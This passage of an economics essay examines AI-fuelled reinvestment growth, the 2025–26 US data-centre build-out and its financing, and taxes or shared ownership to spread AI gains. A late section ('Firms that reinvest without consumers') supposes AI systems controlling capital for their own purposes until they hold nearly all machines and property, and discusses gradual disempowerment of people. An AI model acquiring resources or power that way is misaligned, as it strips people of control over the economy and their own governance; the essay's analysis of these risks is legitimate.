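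In the simulations, if AI capability grows by 20% a year and the government does not respond, consumption is 5% to 12% lower after ten years. For comparison, American consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007–09. GDP might not fall, because AI would also be raising output.

Debt makes the spiral worse, and it isn't included in Imas's model. The top fifth of American earners account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending, and many of them have large mortgages and office jobs that AI could do. Cheaper goods don't reduce their mortgage payments. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the annual loan payments has about a 2% chance of default, which rises to 18% if that income permanently falls by a fifth.

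Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the typical simulation, new work absorbs the people whom AI displaces. In about 14% of them, demand falls short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

The case for a runaway spiral is weaker than the simulations suggest. Chen presents 40% annual growth in AI capability as the runaway case, but by Chen's formula and parameter values, the spiral reinforces itself only above about 44%, and new kinds of work raise that threshold.

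The evidence from wages is thin too. Between 2019 and 2023, pay rose more slowly in American occupations more exposed to AI, but it had also done so between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI existed, and the additional slowdown is too small to distinguish from chance. Labour's share of American income has already fallen by about 19% since 1960, but output still grew several times over as people bought more, firms and governments spent more, or both.

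### When firms could live off one another

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, which expects AI's own use of goods to replace human consumption, argues that consumers mattered in the past because people turned what they consumed into new ideas. Cars, for example, made their owners more mobile, which made other industries more productive. If AI came up with the new ideas, AI-run companies could trade mostly with each other, and the consumer market would become a minor part of the economy.

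Since GDP leaves out intermediate goods, though, firms can replace consumers in the growth figures only if their trade ends in new capital.

Machines would have to build machines without scarce human labour, and at a return high enough to justify delaying consumption. Binder's calculations for an automated industry suggest that this is physically possible. Luxemburg's objection to Tugan-Baranovsky also applies to these calculations, because a table in which inputs and outputs balance doesn't show that anyone would order the goods.

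Firms would also have to keep expecting one another to buy. In the AK economy, firms want capital worth two years' output. If they all expect 18% growth, they buy machines worth 56% of output, households buy the other 44%, and everything sells. If they expect 17%, they plan to invest only 54% of expected output. Households still spend 44% of their income, so firms' sales are almost 4% lower than they expected, and output grows by about 13% instead of 17%. Firms then plan for even less. Economists call this Harrod's instability problem, after Roy Harrod. Lower interest rates could stop the decline, and rates could fall a long way in an economy whose machines earn 40%.

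*Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) presents a school of thought in which firms invest only to keep up with expected sales. In the long run, growth follows spending that doesn't add to productive capacity, such as government purchases, exports and consumption paid for with credit. If that is right, building machines can't drive growth for long, and an AI economy would grow only as fast as governments and households raised their spending. The theory fits ordinary factory owners better than it fits companies racing to build the best AI, which invest well ahead of sales.

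An owner who controls the whole chain of production doesn't need customers. A company with its own mines, chip plants and robots could use its output to build more of them, and a state could do the same, as Soviet planners did when they used steel to build more steelworks. Kalecki remarked that if capitalists did invest as a class, they might do so in the way Tugan-Baranovsky described. Weak demand is therefore less of a threat to growth when a few owners control most of the machines, even though ordinary people would then have the least to spend.

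The essay suggests watching for high unemployment and low inflation alongside strong growth, and for profits that come increasingly from sales to other companies. It also lists a falling consumption share, but that happens in any investment boom, including China's in the 2000s.

### Is output that nobody consumes a gain?

In 1976 Martin Weitzman gave economists a reason to count investment as a benefit. Net product is consumption plus any investment beyond what is needed to replace worn-out capital. Weitzman proved that, in a competitive economy with a constant interest rate and no outside improvement in technology, net product equals the steady level of consumption that would be worth as much as all the consumption people will actually get.

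For example, the AK economy with output of 100 loses 20 to wear, so its net product is 80. If it invests 56% of output, consumption starts at 44 and grows by 18% a year. At a discount rate of 40%, which is what machines earn, all of that consumption is worth 200 today, and so is a steady 80 a year for ever.

Net product is 80 in every row of the next table because the economy has the same machines however it uses its output. The last column shows how long people wait to receive half of the 200.

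| Investment share | Consumption this year | Growth a year | Years until half the value arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 44 | 18% | 3 |
| 80% | 20 | 30% | 7 |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 14 |
| 99% | 1 | 39.5% | 139 |
| 100% | 0 | 40% | never |

At 100% reinvestment, measured net product would start at 80 and grow by 40% a year, but nobody would ever consume any of it. A machine is worth its price only because somebody will eventually consume what it helps to make. At 99%, the machines would have value on paper, but most of that value would go to people not yet born, if their claim on the machines survives that long.

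Weitzman's result also assumes that people choose how much to invest. A household that a government forces to invest 80% of its income would give up some later consumption to have more now, so the market price of new machines overstates their value to the household. Net product then overstates welfare. GDP overstates it even more, because it also counts spending that only replaces worn-out equipment. In an AK economy that lost 25% of its capital a year, that replacement spending would be half of output.

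Neither figure accounts for who consumes the output. If labour's share fell from 60% to 5%, as in Imas's example, output would have to grow twelvefold for total wages to return to their original level. GDP could quadruple while people with no income besides wages got poorer.

Measured consumption can also understate what people gain. Imas cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Avi Collis on benefits that growth accounts miss. A free AI doctor that replaced a paid consultation would lower measured consumption, even if the patient got better advice.

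## Is the present AI build-out growth of this kind?

A few American technology companies already spend far more on machines than their AI sales would justify. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, with Amazon spending the most, at $220 billion. They had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they should spend about as much in the last quarter as in the third.

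The present AI build-out involves heavy spending on machines, but whether it is growth by reinvestment also depends on whether total investment has risen, whether households are consuming less to free resources for it, and whether AI's own output pays for it.

### How large the build-out is

The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals about 2.2% of US GDP, but this is a poor measure of American spending on AI. It includes what they build abroad, and the research organisation Epoch AI puts the American share of their data-centre networking equipment at about 70%. It also includes Amazon's warehouses. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But the figure also leaves out some AI spending, because the companies increasingly lease data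 centres that others pay to build.

The national accounts give a better figure. The economist Jason Furman puts all American spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). That includes ordinary office computers and phone networks, so spending above the 2015–2022 trend is a fairer estimate of what AI has added. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra spending was 1.3% of GDP, or roughly $440 billion a year. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, used a similar method for the first quarter and got 0.8%.

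The table compares this with earlier American investment booms. The historical figures are yearly averages from a March 2026 draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), and the projection comes from the September version.

| | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
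| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, spending above trend (Furman) | third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% |
| AI, projected (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

As a share of GDP, the AI boom is so far larger than the telecoms boom but smaller than the railway boom. If the projection is right, it will exceed both, as well as the canal boom of the 19th century. But about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment that may last only a few years, so the same share of GDP leaves much less capital behind than it did in the railway boom.

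### How Van Nieuwerburgh gets to $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh, who teaches finance at Columbia Business School, starts by estimating that a campus drawing 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power, which leaves 167 megawatts for computers. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so that is enough for some 1,170 racks. At about $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other equipment brings the computing total to $5.6 billion. The building costs another $2.2 billion and the power connections $0.4 billion.

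Multiplying that cost by the capacity that developers have planned gives a national total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to finish 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion. Most of the remaining $2.8 trillion is presumably spending by the end of 2032 on another 118 gigawatts that they would finish later.

The cost per gigawatt is fairly certain, but the number of gigawatts is much less so. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh projected a total of $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP, at the same cost per gigawatt. The total rose by a quarter in six months because the estimate of what developers would build, and when, had changed. Only 36 gigawatts were under construction at the time of the March draft, and announcing a data centre costs far less than building one. Data centres drawing the full 183 gigawatts would use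 as much electricity as about 155 million average American homes, which is more households than the country has. Nearly half of the data centres planned for 2026 already face delays, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CCIA, a technology industry association.

Even if developers build everything, US investment would rise by 3.6 percentage points from its 2025 share of GDP, to 25%. That is slightly below the world average and not high by Asian standards.

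### Other investment has fallen

So far, the build-out has mostly replaced other investment. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that in the three years after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, data-centre investment tripled and total technology investment grew by half. Yet private productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, because companies invested less in other things. In early 2026 an analyst at the research firm Pantheon estimated that American companies' spending on equipment would be shrinking without AI (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

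Total investment has since started to rise. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020 (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Furman finds that business investment is now a larger share of GDP than at any time since 1982. But private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, which offsets about half of what the build-out added.

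Housing accounts for some of the fall. Housing investment has shrunk in six of the last seven quarters. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates, while Rainey says data centres squeezed out home building. Both can be right, because the economy was already close to full employment when the build-out took off, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates, which hurts builders who borrow. Nobody has shown how much of the fall would have happened without the build-out.

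Factory construction matters more for an economy that builds its own machines. After adjusting for construction costs, spending on new factories fell by 22% over the past year, and spending on warehouses and on offices each fell by 13%. Spending on power, which includes oil and gas, rose by 6%. Binder's fastest-growing automated economy puts 17% of its output into machinery and only 0.5% into data centres. The United States already spends several times 0.5% of its output on computing equipment and data centres, but it is building fewer of the factories it would need to make more machines.

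### Where the chips come from

Much of the output from the build-out is counted in other countries' national accounts. About 90% of the high-tech equipment that American companies install comes from abroad, mostly from East Asia, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026). Some of these imports are servers assembled in Mexico with parts exported from the United States, so the charts in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026) also show imports minus exports. These net imports rose from about 30% of high-tech equipment investment in 2019 to about 60% in 2025.

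Since GDP subtracts imports, the build-out adds much less to American output than it costs. Furman estimates the effect with FRB/US, the model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He compares the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its old trend. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP. If 75% of it goes on imports, GDP ends up only about 0.3% higher than it would have been, and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower.

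*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by economists at the Bank of Italy, finds that technology investment accounted for about 20% of American growth in the first nine months of 2025 after subtracting imports. Much larger estimates of AI's share of growth usually don't subtract imports. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore, for example, put technology investment's share at 70% for the first half of the year. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft attributes essentially all growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, but the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2% that quarter (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), so even a small contribution would have equalled all of it.

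The import figures may still make the American share look too small. The price of a server imported from Taiwan or Mexico includes profit for Nvidia, which designs the chips in California and earned a gross margin of 75% in its 2025 financial year. Recording that profit as an American export of services offsets part of the import, so GDP is too low if the accounts miss some of it. CCIA counts American firms' design profits and estimates that about 65 cents of every dollar spent on a US data centre is American value added, compared with 25 cents of each extra dollar in Furman's simulation. CCIA was arguing against chip tariffs that would hurt its members, so its estimate is probably too high, and the true figure could well lie between the two.

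The chips and servers that America imports from Taiwan and South Korea add to those countries' GDP. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, finds that AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Those imports had grown 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown 3%. Taiwan and Mexico accounted for about half of the trade in these goods.

Fiori and colleagues used data from 1993 to 2019 to estimate how other countries fared in earlier American technology booms. Taiwan and Korea gained more than their total trade with the United States would suggest, and Mexico gained about as much as they did. Canada, which trades heavily with the United States but sells it less technology, gained much less. The present boom could benefit Korea even more, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and DRAM prices have risen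 sharply. But part of that gain would come from higher prices per chip, which don't add compute.

### Households have not cut back

American households consumed 68.2% of GDP in September 2025, and there is little sign that they have cut back since. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in both the second and third quarters of 2026, by the first estimates. Output grew at 2.2% in the second quarter and a revised 4.3% in the third, so consumption grew faster than output over the half-year.

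The stock market is probably one reason. Seven companies that benefit from the build-out account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's launch, and people who own their shares can afford to spend more. When Furman adds the stock market gains to the simulation, the effect on GDP doubles to about 0.6%, and unemployment falls by about 0.3 points. The American investment boom has encouraged people to consume more, whereas in the Soviet Union and much of East Asia the state held consumption down to make room for investment.

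That extra spending depends on share prices. If the data-centre boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, Furman's simulation implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The simulation uses only one model and leaves out any productivity gains from AI or the new data centres.

Kaldor's mechanism, in which income moves from workers to owners who save more of it, could still reduce consumption later. Labour's share of American income has been falling, but the decline began long before the build-out. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been small and mixed. AI is therefore unlikely to have moved enough income yet to change how much the country saves.

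The saving could also come from abroad. Waugh calculates that the US goods trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without AI-related trade. But Furman finds that the overall trade balance has hardly changed, because the rest of the deficit shrank. Americans seem to have freed up resources for data centres mainly by investing less in other things and barely increasing their other imports.

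### What pays for it

AI revenue does not yet cover what companies spend on AI. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates it at $100–200 billion a year across all cloud companies and AI developers (Tunguz). This estimate is rough and may already be out of date, because revenue has been growing quickly. It equals between a quarter and a half of the roughly $440 billion a year by which American spending exceeds its old trend. The companies also have to pay for staff and electricity from this revenue.

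Some of this revenue is circular. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI runs its models on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, which runs largely on Amazon's cloud. When an AI developer rents computers with money from its investors, the cloud company records a sale, but no customer has yet paid for anything AI produced. Adding cloud companies' sales to AI developers' sales may also count the same computing twice.

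*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* gives a more optimistic estimate, that a rack of Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. If all of the more than $400 billion that the five largest spenders invested in 2025 earned revenue at the lower rate, it would bring in nearly $600 billion a year. But the three largest cloud companies had total cloud sales of about $350 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and most of that probably came from ordinary services such as web hosting.

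The gap likely has several causes. Many of the data centres weren't finished, large customers negotiate discounts on list prices, and companies use a lot of their computers to train models or run their own products. Meta, for example, uses its data centres mainly for its own services. These uses may pay off eventually, but until they do, somebody else has to finance the chips.

Most of the money for the build-out has come from the companies' older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and office software, but those may no longer earn enough to cover it. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) together raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time would exceed the cash from all their operations. Saxena (2026), in *Capex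 to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a slightly lower projection, with capital spending taking nearly all of that cash.

The companies are therefore turning to lenders. Analysts at Morgan Stanley expect data centres for the largest cloud companies to need about $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside investors. About 40% of the total would be debt, including some $800 billion from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), also predicts a shift from cash to debt. In January, it rated the risks to the financial system as moderate, provided that AI companies meet investors' high expectations of their earnings.

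Much of this borrowing doesn't appear as debt on the technology companies' own balance sheets. Meta initially owned all of Hyperion, a planned two-gigawatt campus that costs about $30 billion, then sold 80% of its equity to outside investors. In deals of this kind, investors own the buildings and the technology company signs a long lease. Loans typically cover 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power connections, while the technology companies fund more of the chip purchases themselves. Lenders accept this because the tenant has a good credit rating, but the building's value still depends on whether anyone wants that much computing in ten years.

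Companies may also be spending more than the returns justify. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models firms competing for a few dominant positions, which gives each a reason to build more than it otherwise would. With data from company accounts, the model implies that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for the economy, and about three times as much if demand for AI responds less to lower prices. The result assumes that most of the market goes to a few winners, and over-investment is smaller if many companies can earn good returns. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the same spending to study what investors expect from AI.

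The build-out is still well short of what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, the point at which automation pays for itself. Advertisers, shoppers and lenders now pay for a large part of the build-out.

### What the figures would have to show

The AI industry would have to earn enough from outside customers to replace its chips and still pay for more. Suppose American companies keep spending $440 billion a year on AI, two thirds of it on computing equipment that lasts five years. After five years, the roughly $290 billion a year they spend on equipment would all go to replacing old machines. Chips might get cheaper in the meantime, but the industry would have to earn at least that much after running costs just to replace its computers. Tunguz estimates that AI revenue must reach $1.2–1.5 trillion a year by 2030 to support the debt, which would take growth of about 55% a year for five years.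 Such growth is possible, since Google's cloud business was growing by 82% a year when Tunguz wrote, though Amazon's was growing by 37%.

For the build-out to be growth of this kind, investment in other machines would have to rise too. More factories, machine tools and power stations alongside the data centres would be much better evidence than a further rise in data-centre spending alone, which could replace investment in housing and offices.

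Falling chip prices and rising chip output would show that the industry can expand quickly enough to supply its own growth. But Fiori and colleagues find that prices of imported computers and chips have started to rise after decades of decline, and Carollo and colleagues find that shortages of data-centre parts have pushed up American inflation. When prices rise, some of the extra spending covers the higher prices instead of buying more compute.

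The data centres would also have to make output grow faster through the work they do, beyond the effect of spending on their construction. Soto and colleagues compared productivity trends in industries more and less exposed to AI and found little change in either group. They conclude that the economy is in a "buildout phase". Carollo and colleagues reach a similar view and think most of the recent rise in American productivity growth began before generative AI. New technologies often take years to raise productivity, so these findings don't rule out a large effect later.

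These signs would be clearer for the whole supply chain than for the United States alone. If Taiwanese chipmakers used their American sales to build more chip plants, and those plants supplied more American data centres, that would be reinvestment, but the American accounts would show only part of it. A better test would be to add up output and investment across all the countries that make AI hardware, and to count the hours of work that go into each new gigawatt of data centres. Nobody seems to publish these combined figures yet.

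## Who would capture the gains?

When an economy consumes less and invests more, the people who gave up consumption may not be the ones who consume more later. Singapore made its workers save, but they owned the savings. Chinese depositors earned very little interest, though rising wages made up for much of the loss. British workers waited decades for higher wages during Engels' pause. If machines did all the work, people might never receive the gains through wages, and anyone without a claim on the machines would depend on other people's willingness to share.

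### Why investment used to raise everyone's pay

In the Solow example, doubling the investment share eventually raises output by 41%. Workers still receive two thirds of output, so wages also rise by 41%, even for a worker who never saved anything. This happens because more machines make each worker more productive and employers compete for workers.

Adding machines stops raising wages if a machine can fully replace a person. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to rent and does the same work as a person. No employer will then pay the person more than $50,000, however many robots there are. Building more robots raises output, but the extra output goes to the robots' owners.

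### Trammell and Patel's argument

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell, who reviewed growth models with Korinek, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel examine what this means for inequality. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns than the poor.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital used to lower its return and raise wages. They compare owners of capital to the owners of the wells in a desert. If the well owners all dig more wells, water becomes cheap, their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. But robots that could replace people would stay useful as they multiplied, so their owners' share of income would rise towards 100%.

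Income would then be at least as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Shares are even more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half hold about 50% of their wealth in housing, which does not help make chips or robots.

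The rich may also earn higher returns, because they can invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't easily buy into. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But Trammell pointed out in a June 2026 interview with Patel that anyone can still invest in most of the market through an index fund. For the quarter of Americans who have no wealth, the bigger obstacle is having nothing to invest.

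### Two families that save different amounts

Suppose the Lees and the Coles each own $1 million of machines, which earn 40% a year after depreciation, as in Korinek and Suh's model. The Lees save 45% of their income and the Coles 30%. The Days own no machines and earn $50,000 a year in wages.

| | Consumption in the first year | Consumption after 20 years | Share of the three families' income, first year | Share after 20 years |
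|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lees | $220,000 | $6.0 million | 47% | 74% |
| Coles | $280,000 | $2.7 million | 47% | 26% |
| Days | $50,000 | $50,000 | 6% | 0.3% |

The Lees' wealth grows by 18% a year and the Coles' by 12%. After five years the Lees both own and consume more than the Coles, and after fifty years they own 93% of the two families' combined wealth. The Coles still get richer, and after twenty years they consume almost ten times as much as they did at the start. The Days consume no more than before, because other people's saving no longer raises their wages.

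In the past, fortunes rarely grew like this for long, because heirs squandered them or founders gave them away. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending the money. In the interview, Imas objected that people usually accumulate wealth for status and then spend it. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, and Trammell added that some rich people already seem to be exceptions. If some owners never stop accumulating, their wealth grows faster than everyone else's until they own most of the total.

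### Would labour's share fall that far?

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that a rising capital share is plausible but a share of 100% is not. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines replace people perfectly or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine, however many already exist, earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine must earn 33% a year indefinitely. Otherwise investment eventually stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

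The 33% hurdle applies to chips, which are a small part of the capital in Binder's fastest-growing economy. For equipment that depreciated by 7% a year, the hurdle would be only 10%. But Albrecht is right that machines would have to clear the hurdle at every stage, and a shortage of land or energy could prevent that.

People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it. In the Stratechery essay *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and employs about 1% now, yet people found new and better-paid jobs. Imas has some experimental evidence that people value work more when a human does it. People offered much more for an art print by a person than for one by AI. Their offers for the human print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their offers for the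 AI print.

Trammell doubts that such work would dominate the economy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that machines would supply all the horses and yurts anyone wanted, and that people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

Heavy reinvestment makes it even harder for human work to keep a large share of income. If machines build all the machines, wages can come only from what people consume. In an economy that reinvests 56% of its output, labour's share can't exceed 44%, even if people consume nothing but human services. If human services make up a quarter of consumption, labour's share is 11%.

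### Wages, consumption and relative wealth

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output grows tenfold and labour's share drops from 60% to 12%, total wages double. Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay saying that wages could be very high even with full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall.

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe for 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, while labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. If labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, total wages are almost the same as without AI (45% of 132 is 59.4, compared with 60), and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. But wages in office, sales and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as electrical work, are 34% higher.

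Consumption also depends on what people own. In the version of Bayraktar's model where automation increases the capital stock, average consumption rises, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages, but it would cut average consumption by 15% and the capital stock by 39%.

People disagree about whether relative wealth matters at all. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a long life with a thousand times as much wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks a very small tax could make everyone rich if people could still collect it. The AK economy supports his claim that the tax could be small. Paying people as much as the whole population consumed before the boom would take 15% of output after ten years of 18% growth, and less than 3% after twenty.

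Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they meet every material need. Mowshowitz points out that even if robots could produce enough for everyone, a family with no income would depend on redistribution or charity. He also thinks people are often right to fear great wealth, because the rich can turn it into political power.

### Ways to spread the ownership

Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. In the AK economy, the tax would permanently slow growth by reducing saving. If the government took 25% of what machines earn after depreciation and paid it out in cash, annual growth would fall from 18% to 13% by Korinek and Suh's formula. After twenty years, the economy would be 58% smaller than without the tax.

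Owners could also shift their investment abroad. An investor who puts all new money into a lower-tax country would take almost a decade to double their holdings there if capital earns 5% a year, but less than a year if it earns 100%.

Albrecht argues that until full automation, workers would pay much of a capital tax through lower wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays workers 67, capital loses 5% of its value a year to wear, and savers require a 5% return after tax. If the government takes half of what capital earns after wear, savers build fewer machines until each one earns 15% a year, which covers 5% each for wear, tax and the saver. Output eventually settles at 82 and wages at 54. The tax raises about 9 a year but workers lose about 12, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

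That result depends on savers refusing to accept less than a 5% return. Owners who accumulate for status or power would probably go on saving, and they would bear more of the tax. With full automation, wages no longer depend on the number of machines, so the tax slows growth instead of lowering wages.

A steady tax on consumption avoids this problem. Suppose $125 buys $100 of goods after tax. A family that invests the $125 at 40% has $175 a year later, which buys $140 of goods. Waiting a year buys 40% more, as it would without the tax, so the family has no reason to save less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, therefore expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink. But a flat consumption tax doesn't stop the Lees from getting richer faster than the Coles. Reinvestment also falls somewhat if poorer families spend more of the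 cash they receive from the tax than richer families would have.

The government could use the revenue to buy shares and hand them out, as Trammell suggested to Patel. In the AK economy with output of 100, owners spend 44 on consumption, and the same tax would take 8.8 of that. If that money buys new machines for a public fund, investment rises from 56% of output to about 65%. A fund that reinvested all its income would own nearly half of all machines after ten years, but it would have paid out nothing by then. If it paid out 55% of its income, as the private owners do, it would own 27%.

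The table shows how each proposal would affect reinvestment in the AK economy, which otherwise invests 56% of its output.

| Proposal | What people receive | Effect on reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 25% on capital income | Cash | Falls to 46% of output |
| Flat consumption tax | Cash | Hardly changes if everyone saves alike |
| Consumption tax that buys shares | Shares or dividends | Rises to 65% at first |
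| Sovereign wealth fund (the state owns the shares) | Dividends | Depends on the payout; the fund must reinvest 45% of its income to keep its share of the economy |
| Universal basic capital (each person gets a share) | Dividends | Hardly changes if it happens once; falls if owners expect more transfers |
| Permits to build robots and compute | Cash from permit sales | The state limits it directly |

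Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, favour either universal basic capital or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. They argue that people must not be able to sell their basic capital shares, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again. They expect a tax on AI software, such as a charge per unit of text that a model processes, to lose its effect over time, because software is easy to copy and most income would eventually go to the owners of scarcer chips and robots.

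Imas worries that a population living on government cheques would be at the mercy of whoever held office, and thinks it would be safer for people to own shares. But somebody has to choose the shares, and the winning companies may not exist yet.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) supports taxing or sharing wealth instead of income. In its simulation, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax with a basic income hardly changes it. The model assumes that the economy always produces at full capacity, so it is a poor guide to the damage a badly designed tax could do.

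In countries that import their AI, a tax on residents' wealth doesn't cover the capital that foreigners own. In Wossnig's model, foreign owners collect licence fees and gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. The country can still tax AI sales within its borders, or the fees as they leave. Trammell recommends that poorer countries buy shares in the AI supply chain early.

### Firms that reinvest without consumers

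These proposals all assume that people own the machines or can tax them. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems control part of the capital and reinvest its income for their own purposes. They point out that it makes no difference to people who are left out whether the profits go to foreigners or to machines.

AI-run firms could end up with most of the economy without taking anything from anyone, simply by saving more, as the Lees do. Suppose they control 1% of all machines and reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 40% a year, while human owners consume part of their income and their capital grows by 18%. After 27 years the AI-run firms control half of all machines, and after another 27 they control 99%. Patel expects competition to favour such firms, because those that most want to grow will become the most common.

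Consumption taxes would raise little from firms that don't serve consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly, which they compare to harvesting a growing resource. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. In the AK economy with capital of 200, a 4% tax would give people 8 of the 100 units produced each year, and the economy would still grow by 36% a year.

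The 4% depends heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. The household in Korinek and Suh's model tires of it faster, so it would take 22% of the capital each year.

Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but that they assume, without saying so, that people will stay in control. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. If they can't, he thinks they will have trouble doing business, and that a system of property rights that excludes them may not last. He adds that consumption taxes would speed up the shift of wealth to AI systems, because those taxes fall only on people. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys the property laws of 2025.

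Trammell and Patel reply that people could keep political power without being useful workers. They argue that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, and that AI may give more people this ability, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work.

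A reader who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper that Duvenaud also worked on, answered this in a comment under their essay. Governments have needed people as officials, soldiers and police, and have had to fear their revolts. The commenter expects machines to end these dependencies at about the same time as they replace workers. Biological weapons also threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, so the state would have a reason to tighten its control over a population able to make these weapons.

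No country has been in this position, so there is no direct evidence for either side. The commenter has the stronger case on weapons, since threatening to kill mainly other people is a poor way to bargain with machines. Elections and property laws could survive for a while after people are no longer useful. If they eventually weaken, people would do better to own shares before that happens than to rely on a later government to tax the owners. But the shares would be worth something only while courts enforced shareholders' rights and the firms still paid dividends.

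## What does this imply for forecasts of when transformative AI arrives?

People who want to own shares before AI takes over most work need some idea of how long they have. Transformative AI involves two dates, though forecasts often give only one. One is when AI becomes able to do most of the work people do now, and the other is when the economy starts to grow much faster. Investment affects both, because AI developers need compute to build more capable systems, and everyone else needs machines, buildings and power to put those systems to work.

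### Being able to do the work, and doing it

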